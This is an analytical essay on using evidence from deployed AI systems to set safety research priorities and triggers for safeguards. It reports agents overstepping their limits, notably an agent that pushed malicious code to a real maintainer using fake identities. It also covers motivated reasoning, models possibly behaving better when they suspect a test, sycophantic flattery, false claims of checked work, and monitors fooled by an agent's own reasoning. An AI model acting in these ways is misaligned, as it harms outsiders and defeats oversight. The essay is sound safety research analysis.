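*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper by the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. An indicator is something analysts expect to see if a threat is growing, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. The paper proposes seven indicators of AI escaping human control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It grades the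 evidence from level 0, where nobody has observed any of the indicators, through level 1, where they appear only in research, to level 5, where people can no longer correct the system.

The distinction between indicators and indications is useful because it stops analysts from treating a plausible fear as an observation. The warning levels are less satisfactory. Level 3 requires several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear whether one of these is enough. The scale also doesn't adjust for how much the systems are used, so the warning level could rise with use even while the systems get safer.

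The two methods can work together in cyber security. Suppose the hypothesis is that agents now let people with no hacking skill break into company networks. A canary for this would be an open-weight model, whose safeguards attackers could strip out, that can beat the same network Claude Mythos Preview beat in April. Testers can watch for that before any attack takes place.

The next step is to ask what investigators would see in real attacks if the hypothesis were true, and whether they would also see it if the hypothesis were false. The obvious alternative explanation is that skilled attackers are getting more done.

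| Sign | If novices can now break in | If skilled attackers are working faster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and number of attacks | Up | Up |
| Who is behind them | Many people with no earlier record | Mostly known groups, each with more victims |
| Quality of the work | A competent break-in followed by clumsy mistakes over the ransom | Competent throughout |

The first sign would appear under either explanation, so it cannot help us choose between them. It is also the closest of the three to what the National Cyber Security Centre reported. Evidence of the other two is worth collecting, but it has to come from victims and the police because AI companies cannot see how people use downloaded models.

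Suppose that investigators then find newcomers behind 15 of 50 break-ins in autumn, up from 5 of 50 in spring. How far this should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose an analyst gives the hypothesis a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, and thinks such a rise is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After seeing the rise, the analyst should put the odds at 9 to 7, or about 56%. That is a real change but not proof, because the rise could have other explanations. For example, known attackers might have taken new names after arrests, and novices may be overrepresented among solved cases because they are easier to catch. These numbers are invented, and real analysts would disagree about the factor of three, but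 writing it down shows them what they disagree about.

### Can records of use warn of a sudden jump?

An ability that is about to arrive leaves almost no trace in records of use, because people don't keep giving a model jobs it fails at. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from small interactive environments, show how quickly an ability can arrive. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reported in another post that month that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

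No study of conversations in March could have predicted this, and the test didn't predict it either. A score under 1% looks the same whether success is eight months or eight years away, and we can't tell from only the first and last scores whether models improved steadily in between. The objection is therefore right about usage data, but it also applies to most measurements taken before a jump, including the benchmarks people might prefer.

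The usual reply is that records of use are meant instead to show where existing abilities will spread. A score of 70% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether accountants, hackers or schoolchildren will be the first to rely on what the models have learned. Approval settings, new tools and the habits of the heaviest users can help predict this, if other people follow them. Also, the difference between 70.3% and 100% came from the setup, not from a new model. Users build setups that no evaluator has thought of, so an ability may first show up in the records of what they accomplish.

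How much warning this provides depends on how long abilities take to spread. Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments could prepare for AI's effects because the technologies then changing society had been in research for well over a decade. Governments could have followed synthetic media, for example, long before deepfakes became common. The gap between research and wide use has since shrunk a great deal. Judging by the cyber dates, it may now be a matter of months. Anthropic publishes its usage statistics for a given spring in June, so an ability that spreads in eight weeks could be in wide use before anyone publishes figures on it.

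## How findings can set research priorities

If a new ability can be in wide use within two months, researchers have little time to decide which of its problems to study. Monitoring also turns up far more oddities than any laboratory can investigate, and many are fakes, one-offs or faults in the software around a model. Getting from an observation to a useful piece of research takes roughly six steps:

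1. Check that the finding is real by comparing different kinds of evidence.
2. Reproduce it under controlled conditions.
3. Look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.
4. Rank the problem against others.
5. Test a remedy on the reproduced failure.
6. Measure the failure again in ordinary use.

The order is flexible. A developer whose product is hurting people should withdraw it before anyone knows the cause. Findings also have to be roughly ranked early, because reproducing a failure can take months.

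### When the evidence seems to conflict

Suppose public reports of agents overstepping their instructions rise fivefold in six months, while the company's random samples show a steady 20 cases per 100,000 sessions. Then an agent breaks into a hospital's network. All three pieces of evidence can be accurate. More use and a greater willingness to post could together produce the rise in reports, as they may have for the posts on X about scheming. If a failure like the break-in happens once in 10 million sessions, a random sample of 50,000 has a 0.5% chance of containing one, so the company's samples would probably miss it.

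Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that databases built on news stories favour novel or emotive events, and that experiments can't show how common a behaviour is in the real world. Company records can, but only for failures the grader detects. When these sources disagree, it's usually better to ask how they could all be true than to pick the one that seems most trustworthy.

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
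|---|---|
| People use agents more | Reports per session stay flat |
| People post more of what they see | Reports per session also rise for an old model that nobody has changed |
| One model or product got worse | The rate rises there and falls elsewhere |
| A rare, severe failure is spreading | Cases turn up in a large sample of sessions where agents could do serious damage |
| The grader misses a new kind of failure | People find it in sessions that the grader passed |

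### The UK test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left internet access on and turned the developers' cyber safeguards off to see the most the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The agent was running Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. A human reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

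Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used. UK AISI warned that it couldn't say how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

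Mistakes in the instructions can't fully explain the agents' unsanctioned actions. Some instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

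UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its work by 1 October. UK AISI could have stopped there, but protecting outsiders from future tests doesn't explain why the model attacked a stranger. That explanation matters to anyone who plans to leave a similar agent unsupervised on a long task.

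### Replaying the attack

When an agent's transcript gets too long for the model to handle, the agent replaces it with a summary and continues from there. To investigate the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading wording, such as the use of "persona" to refer to a real person, and then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human unconnected to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

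Starting from each edited summary, they either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses from outside services, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, where preparing an attack counted as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

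Those three runs are concerning, as Järviniemi and colleagues say, but the other 22 are informative too. In those, a direct prohibition stopped the model when 16 facts about the victim had not. Anthropic found something similar when it studied other incidents in September. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, but it did so much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Models may respond more to a lack of permission than to the prospect of harm, although in one of Anthropic's cases Mythos 5 did stop when it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. An experiment could test the idea by varying permission and harm separately.

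Anthropic also replayed the UK incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In UK AISI's version, five other models also attacked frequently, even after clarifications that led them to say, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

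### From one scenario to a hundred

Replaying one incident can't show whether the behaviour is specific to that transcript, so Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often agents tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
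| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The behaviour clearly occurs in more than one transcript and in more than one company's models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their reasons for holding back differed. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier.

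Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they knew they were being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. UK AISI's caution seems right, because the rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

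A model that recognises a simulation can also behave worse than it would in reality. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, because the models in the real incidents also claimed that their targets were simulated.

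### Looking for the cause

Those claims rested on poor reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that his project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers, models took the date, 2026, as a sign that their surroundings were artificial.

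Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that would let the agent continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They add that less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. In one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, were much more likely to read it as real than Mythos 5 had been during the attack.

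This is fairly good evidence of bias, but it doesn't show where the bias comes from. An agent told that it is in an exercise has some reason to expect a simulated world, and because the maintainer was real, an agent had little need for a bad argument to conclude that he was. A stronger test would be a task that the agent could finish only if its target were real. If the errors then reversed direction, it would be hard to explain them by the agent's expectations.

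The incident raised the question of whether training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. UK AISI couldn't answer it without detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic had already looked for the cause of its own incidents and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, but it didn't become more common as that training went on. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis.

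Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning partly remedied the problem, reducing biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These results all come from tests, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where people aren't asking Claude to attack anything. Measuring how often it happens in real agent sessions would show whether that is true.

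Anthropic also corrected its first diagnosis. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the model's statements didn't justify such strong claims about what it believed. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the same reasoning, which claimed that nothing real was at stake. Building monitors that don't rely on an agent's own account is now a separate research problem.

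### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI acted much faster on its sycophantic GPT-4o update, partly because it could reverse the update without understanding what had caused the sycophancy. It began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's system prompt to limit the flattery. On Monday they began rolling back the update.

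Besides the testers' vague unease, OpenAI missed other signals before launch. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users. But this research was not yet part of the release process, so OpenAI couldn't use it to help decide whether the testers or the happy trial users were right.

OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model flatter users. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also used those votes to judge the update in its trial, so a model that had learned to win votes through flattery was likely to do well there too. Researchers testing a remedy should use a measure that was not used to train the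 model.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a launch even when nobody could measure them precisely. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to try new versions first on volunteers who would give direct feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes planned changes to training.

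The company's detailed account, from 2 May, doesn't give the rate of sycophantic answers before, during or after the update. It shows that the company had restored the old version, but not how sycophantic that version was or whether the new tests catch the problem. Answering those questions would require using the same grader to score random conversations from all three periods and from later models, and reporting the results for personal advice separately because flattery does the most harm there.

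### Ranking three failures

A company can't give every confirmed failure this much attention. One way to choose is to estimate how much harm a research project would prevent:

priority = frequency × severity × trend × tractability

Frequency is the number of cases per million sessions, and severity is the harm each case causes. Trend is the factor by which cases per session are expected to grow over the next year if nobody intervenes. Tractability is the share of cases that a project to fix the failure could prevent. The three failures below are invented, and the projects to fix them cost the same.

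| What the agent does | Cases per million sessions | Most likely cost per case | Growth in a year | Share preventable | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims to have checked its work | 2,000 | $10 | 1× | 50% | $10,000 |
| Deletes files without permission | 200 | $200 | 1.5× | 40% | $24,000 |
| Breaks into another company's systems | 1 | $20,000 | 3× | 20% | $12,000 |

On these figures, the company should work on deletions first, but $20,000 is only the most likely cost of a break-in. Suppose 5% of break-ins cost $2 million because the agent reaches something important. The average cost of a break-in is then $119,000 and the priority is $71,400, almost three times that of deletions. Even if the chance of a $2 million break-in were just over 1%, break-ins would come first.

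If break-ins instead turned out to cost $5,000 each, their priority would fall to $3,000 and they would rank last. The best next project may therefore be a quick study of what such agents can reach once inside, before anyone commits a year to a fix. The frequency is also uncertain, because a single case in a million sessions is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million.

Scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and adding up the points would be easier for many organisations, but it hides large differences in severity. A break-in that costs 2,000 times as much as a false claim could score at most four points more. Multiplying the factors lets anyone push a problem to the top by imagining a large enough disaster, so the company should ask what evidence supports the 5%, such as near misses or a test in which agents reached critical systems.

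### Does monitoring favour what is easy to see?

The formula can rank only the failures that somebody has listed, so the main objection to letting monitoring set the agenda is that researchers and their managers may drift towards problems with good data, even without deciding to. When agents delete files, users post angry complaints, and researchers get plenty of examples and a failure rate that can fall within months. But a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has a measured frequency of zero, and if an agent successfully sabotaged safety research, nobody would report it.

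By default, research priorities based on monitoring records neglect dangers that have not yet been observed. The most direct remedy is to reserve part of the research budget for dangers that theory suggests, whatever the records show. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for models sabotaging AI safety research and confirmed no cases in four models. A ranking based on observed frequency would therefore have given this work a score of zero. UK AISI later extended the method to newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, because it reasoned that misaligned behaviour in safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

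There is no good formula for the size of the reserve, but a company should fix it in advance, or each new incident will reduce it. There is some reason to trust theory, since UK AISI described the deception it saw in July as a kind that had until recently been largely theoretical. But theory-led experiments also have problems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise complaints that many experiments on scheming test no clear hypothesis, or measure capability rather than propensity. Evidence from deployed systems can correct some of these problems.

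Researchers can also search the records for precursors, milder forms of the failures they fear. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat agents' willingness to ignore instructions, bypass safeguards and lie to users as possible precursors of more strategic scheming. In another case, an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. Anthropic called the incident a real-world warning sign and looked for similar misconduct in controlled simulations of models from six companies.

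A precursor is useful only if somebody asks what a worse version would look like and builds a test for it. Before the 2026 incidents came to light, Anthropic had already seen Claude Fable 5 justify price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview search for users' credentials. It recognised both as milder forms of what Mythos 5 later did. But it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

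Companies can also sample high-stakes sessions more heavily, as OpenAI's researchers propose to do in their simulations. If reviewers read 10,000 sessions a month and only 1 in 1,000 involves critical systems, a random sample would give them about 10 of those, while reserving half their reviews for such sessions would give them 5,000. Anthropic took a similar approach when it searched transcripts after its own incidents. It used a low-compute scan of 481 million transcripts to look for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million, about 2%, that the scan picked out. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents because it didn't cover some transcripts that had internet access.

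These methods answer the objection best for dangers that have a milder form or that someone has already imagined. They help little with failures that nobody records, such as those on a criminal's own copy of an open-weight model.

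## When findings should trigger safeguards

Research into a failure can take months, and a developer may have to protect people before the research is finished. Adding safeguards early costs money and takes away useful applications, perhaps to prevent a harm that would never have occurred, but a developer that waits may not have time to build them. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can yet foresee its harms well enough to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive.

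The dilemma is milder for a chatbot on a company's own servers than for an open-weight model, because the company can change the chatbot for every user within days, while nobody can recall an open-weight model. In both cases, it helps to decide in advance how to respond to a finding. A developer can do this by setting a trigger, which is a level of an indicator at which the developer commits to a stated safeguard.

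### How early to act

Suppose an indicator doubles every d months and becomes dangerous at level D, and a company needs T months to detect the change and prepare a safeguard. During those T months the indicator will double T/d times, growing by a factor of 2^(T/d). To be ready when it reaches D, the company has to act at:

trigger = D × 2^(−T/d)

Suppose a company's agents can make payments without asking the user. The company believes its fraud team couldn't cope with more than 100,000 such payments a day, so D is 100,000. If payments double every 4 months and the safeguard takes 8 months to put in place, payments will double twice in that time, so the trigger is 25,000 a day. If payments double every 2 months, they will double four times, so the trigger is 6,250 a day.

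If the company misjudges the growth, its safeguards may be late. For example, if it starts work at 25 and the doubling time then drops to two months, payments will reach 100 after four months, when the work is only half done.

The company can wait longer to act if it designs and tests the safeguard in advance. With payments doubling every 4 months, cutting T from 8 months to 2 would raise the trigger from 25 to about 71. Without this preparation, a further two-month delay in seeing the figures would lower the trigger from 25 to about 18.

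This assumes steady growth, a known danger level and an indicator that tracks the danger. An ability that appears suddenly, as success on ARC-AGI-3 did, has no useful doubling time beforehand. The danger level is usually the least certain number. If the danger could begin anywhere between 50 and 100, a cautious company would use 50, which halves the trigger from 25 to 12.5.

### How sure to be

The formula treats the danger as certain to arrive. When it isn't, a company can compare expected costs, and act when:

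p × L > C

A safeguard is worth building when the probability of harm without it, multiplied by the loss it would avert, exceeds its cost. For example, a $2 million safeguard that would avert a $50 million loss is worth building once the probability passes 4%.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst loss of control over AI should make governments treat it as a security priority. The rule leads to the same conclusion because the loss would be so large. But which safeguards are worth having also depends on what each one costs and how much of the loss it would prevent.

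The evidence behind p can also be misleading. A low trigger produces false alarms, so the company pays for safeguards it didn't need, while a high trigger misses real dangers. Suppose a real danger has a 10% chance of developing this year, and the safeguard prevents the whole loss if the warning comes in time. The last three columns give the expected cost of each trigger in millions of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

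| Trigger | False alarms when there is no danger | Real dangers missed | Safeguard $2m, loss $50m | Safeguard $2m, loss $150m | Safeguard $10m, loss $50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 1.34 | 1.84 | 5.70 |
| 25 | 20% | 15% | 1.28 | 2.78 | 3.40 |
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 2.21 | 6.21 | 3.05 |

With a $2 million safeguard and a $50 million loss, a trigger of 25 is the cheapest by a small margin. If the loss triples, the best trigger falls to 10 because missed warnings matter more. If the safeguard costs five times as much instead, false alarms matter more and the best trigger rises to 50.

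A company pays for its own safeguards, but other people may bear most of the loss if something goes wrong, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke in. A company that weighs the cost of a safeguard against only its own losses will therefore set its triggers too high.

### Thresholds in real policies

Company policies rarely contain numbers like these. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted policies to specify what protection must be in place when risk reaches each level. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

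All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, so outsiders can't hold them to those thresholds. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, which is one of the main uses of monitoring deployed systems. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse.

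Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may therefore encourage developers to keep their thresholds vague, since precise ones are easier to break.

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since that review. The company now asks for strong arguments that the risk is low, instead of setting fixed lists of controls for future models, an approach it came to find too rigid. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four "capability or usage" thresholds.

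| Threshold | Role of evidence from use | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Small, though reports of misuse help test the safeguards | Maintain filters, access controls and security at their current strength or better |
| AI can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Small | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat |
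| AI that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely | Large | Publish the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring practices and the level of risk |
| AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Moderate, mostly from use inside the company | Strengthen security, log and analyse AI development, assess alignment and seek outside review |

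For the weapons thresholds, developers have mostly relied on tests before release, and have acted without waiting for proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that new models would help someone create biological weapons. Acting without proof follows from the expected-cost rule when the possible loss is enormous.

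The sabotage threshold depends most on how people use the system. A model could cross it without changing if staff gave it more access and checked its work less. Anthropic could measure this directly by tracking, for example, the share of critical code changes that agents make without human review. But the policy gives no such number, and the company's own commitment at this threshold is mainly to disclose. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it will detail its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices.

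Relying on tests alone would be risky for any of the four. Anthropic told investors that its models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that it may discover these abilities only after deployment has led to serious incidents (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives evidence from deployed models a more formal role. Companies that sign it must keep monitoring a model after release and may proceed only while they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, they must respond, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. However, each company defines its own risk levels, so the code can't be stricter than the definitions the EU's AI Office allows.

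The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. One rated "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm even before it is released. In cyber security, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI has given this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute said in December that its test results supported the rating.

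The extra requirement makes sense after the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. But the framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, so an outsider who knows the rating still doesn't know how well the company has contained the model.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest case of a company acting on a forecast. The threshold requires the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply from year to year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year, not 18-fold. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster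 progress.

The policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened to it before.

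Benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it. That delay is part of T in the trigger formula, so a company that waits for the scores must set a lower trigger or act late. Anthropic was therefore right in principle to act on what it expected. The observed evidence was less clear, since Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

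A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, though, and Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Anthropic could do the same for the pace of its research by publishing the acceleration it expects and a date, or by giving both to an outside reviewer if publishing them would help competitors. Otherwise a company could declare such a threshold met or unmet whenever that suited it.

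At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and outside review of its risk reports. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its goals for this threshold early, on 6 October, with an internal method that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

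The policy sets no deadline for the rest once Anthropic meets the threshold, and the plan doesn't require the company to stop training in the meantime. The policy also recommends stricter protections for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to on its own. These include defences against attackers backed by leading states and limits on what even a company's chief executive can do with its models.

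### From more measurement to a pause

A stronger response is worth choosing over a weaker one only if the extra loss it prevents outweighs its extra cost. Suppose a failure would cost $100 million. Narrowing an agent's permissions costs $0.5 million and prevents half the loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 1%. Withdrawing the agent costs $20.5 million and prevents the whole loss, so it is better than doing nothing if the probability is above 20.5%. But withdrawal costs $20 million more than narrowing permissions and prevents an additional $50 million in losses, so it is the better of the two only if the probability is above 40%.

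The easiest response to a finding is to measure more. This prevents no harm by itself, so it is worth doing only if the result could change what the company does next. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive without help into a "checkpoint", which prompts further tests and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. A checkpoint suits an early warning sign that often gives false alarms, provided the further tests have a deadline.

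Narrower permissions are somewhat more disruptive, because some tasks will fail or need a person's approval. A company worried about payments could require approval only for payments above $500. It can also undo the change in a day if the alarm proves false, so narrowing permissions is a good response to uncertain evidence.

Staged release gives a model to a few users first, which lets defenders use its abilities before attackers can. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, but it offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted through programmes for cyber security and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Staged release can also reduce a developer's lead. Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model from February to June,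 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this probably gave up much of its lead of several months, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports.

What a company learns from a staged release depends on who takes part. Even if vetted users run 1 million sessions without a serious failure, a general release with 10 million sessions a day could still cause up to about 30 a day. Vetted users also have little reason to attempt the crimes the company worries about, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence about misuse. A staged release also gains the company only limited time, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

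Withdrawal is quick when an older version is ready to take over, as it was for GPT-4o, but it gets harder as people build on a model. A hospital that has arranged its work around a model may not be able to switch immediately, and some users may move to a product with weaker safeguards. A company can reduce these problems by keeping the previous version running and rehearsing the switch, just as designing a safeguard early shortens T.

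A pause in development is usually the costliest response. It gives a developer time to prepare for its next model but does nothing about models already in use. In late November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic used the time to move staff to this work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

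Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing of 26 October, so the threshold that the company said it had met on 10 November was probably not the cause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had caused the delay. The most expensive safeguard of the autumn therefore seems to have come from the leadership's general judgement, and no published trigger would have required it.

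Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The delay is probably real, since lying to investors is illegal, but outsiders can't tell how long it lasts or whether the work it was meant to allow is complete.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. Suppose each model takes 90 days to produce and can't help with the next until the wait is over. The cycle would lengthen by at most 16% with a 14-day wait and 83% with a 75-day wait, the midpoint of Amodei's range. The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model.

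### Thresholds revised under pressure

Developers can most easily keep to a safety threshold while their models are far from reaching it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

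Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a dangerously capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors have strong safeguards. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race, which is when companies will be most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

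Critics accept some of this reasoning but still see a loss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments. He points out that Anthropic describes its industry-wide recommendations as what safety would take, so by its own account doing less isn't enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, counters that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also means that outsiders should never have counted on the old promise to hold under competition.

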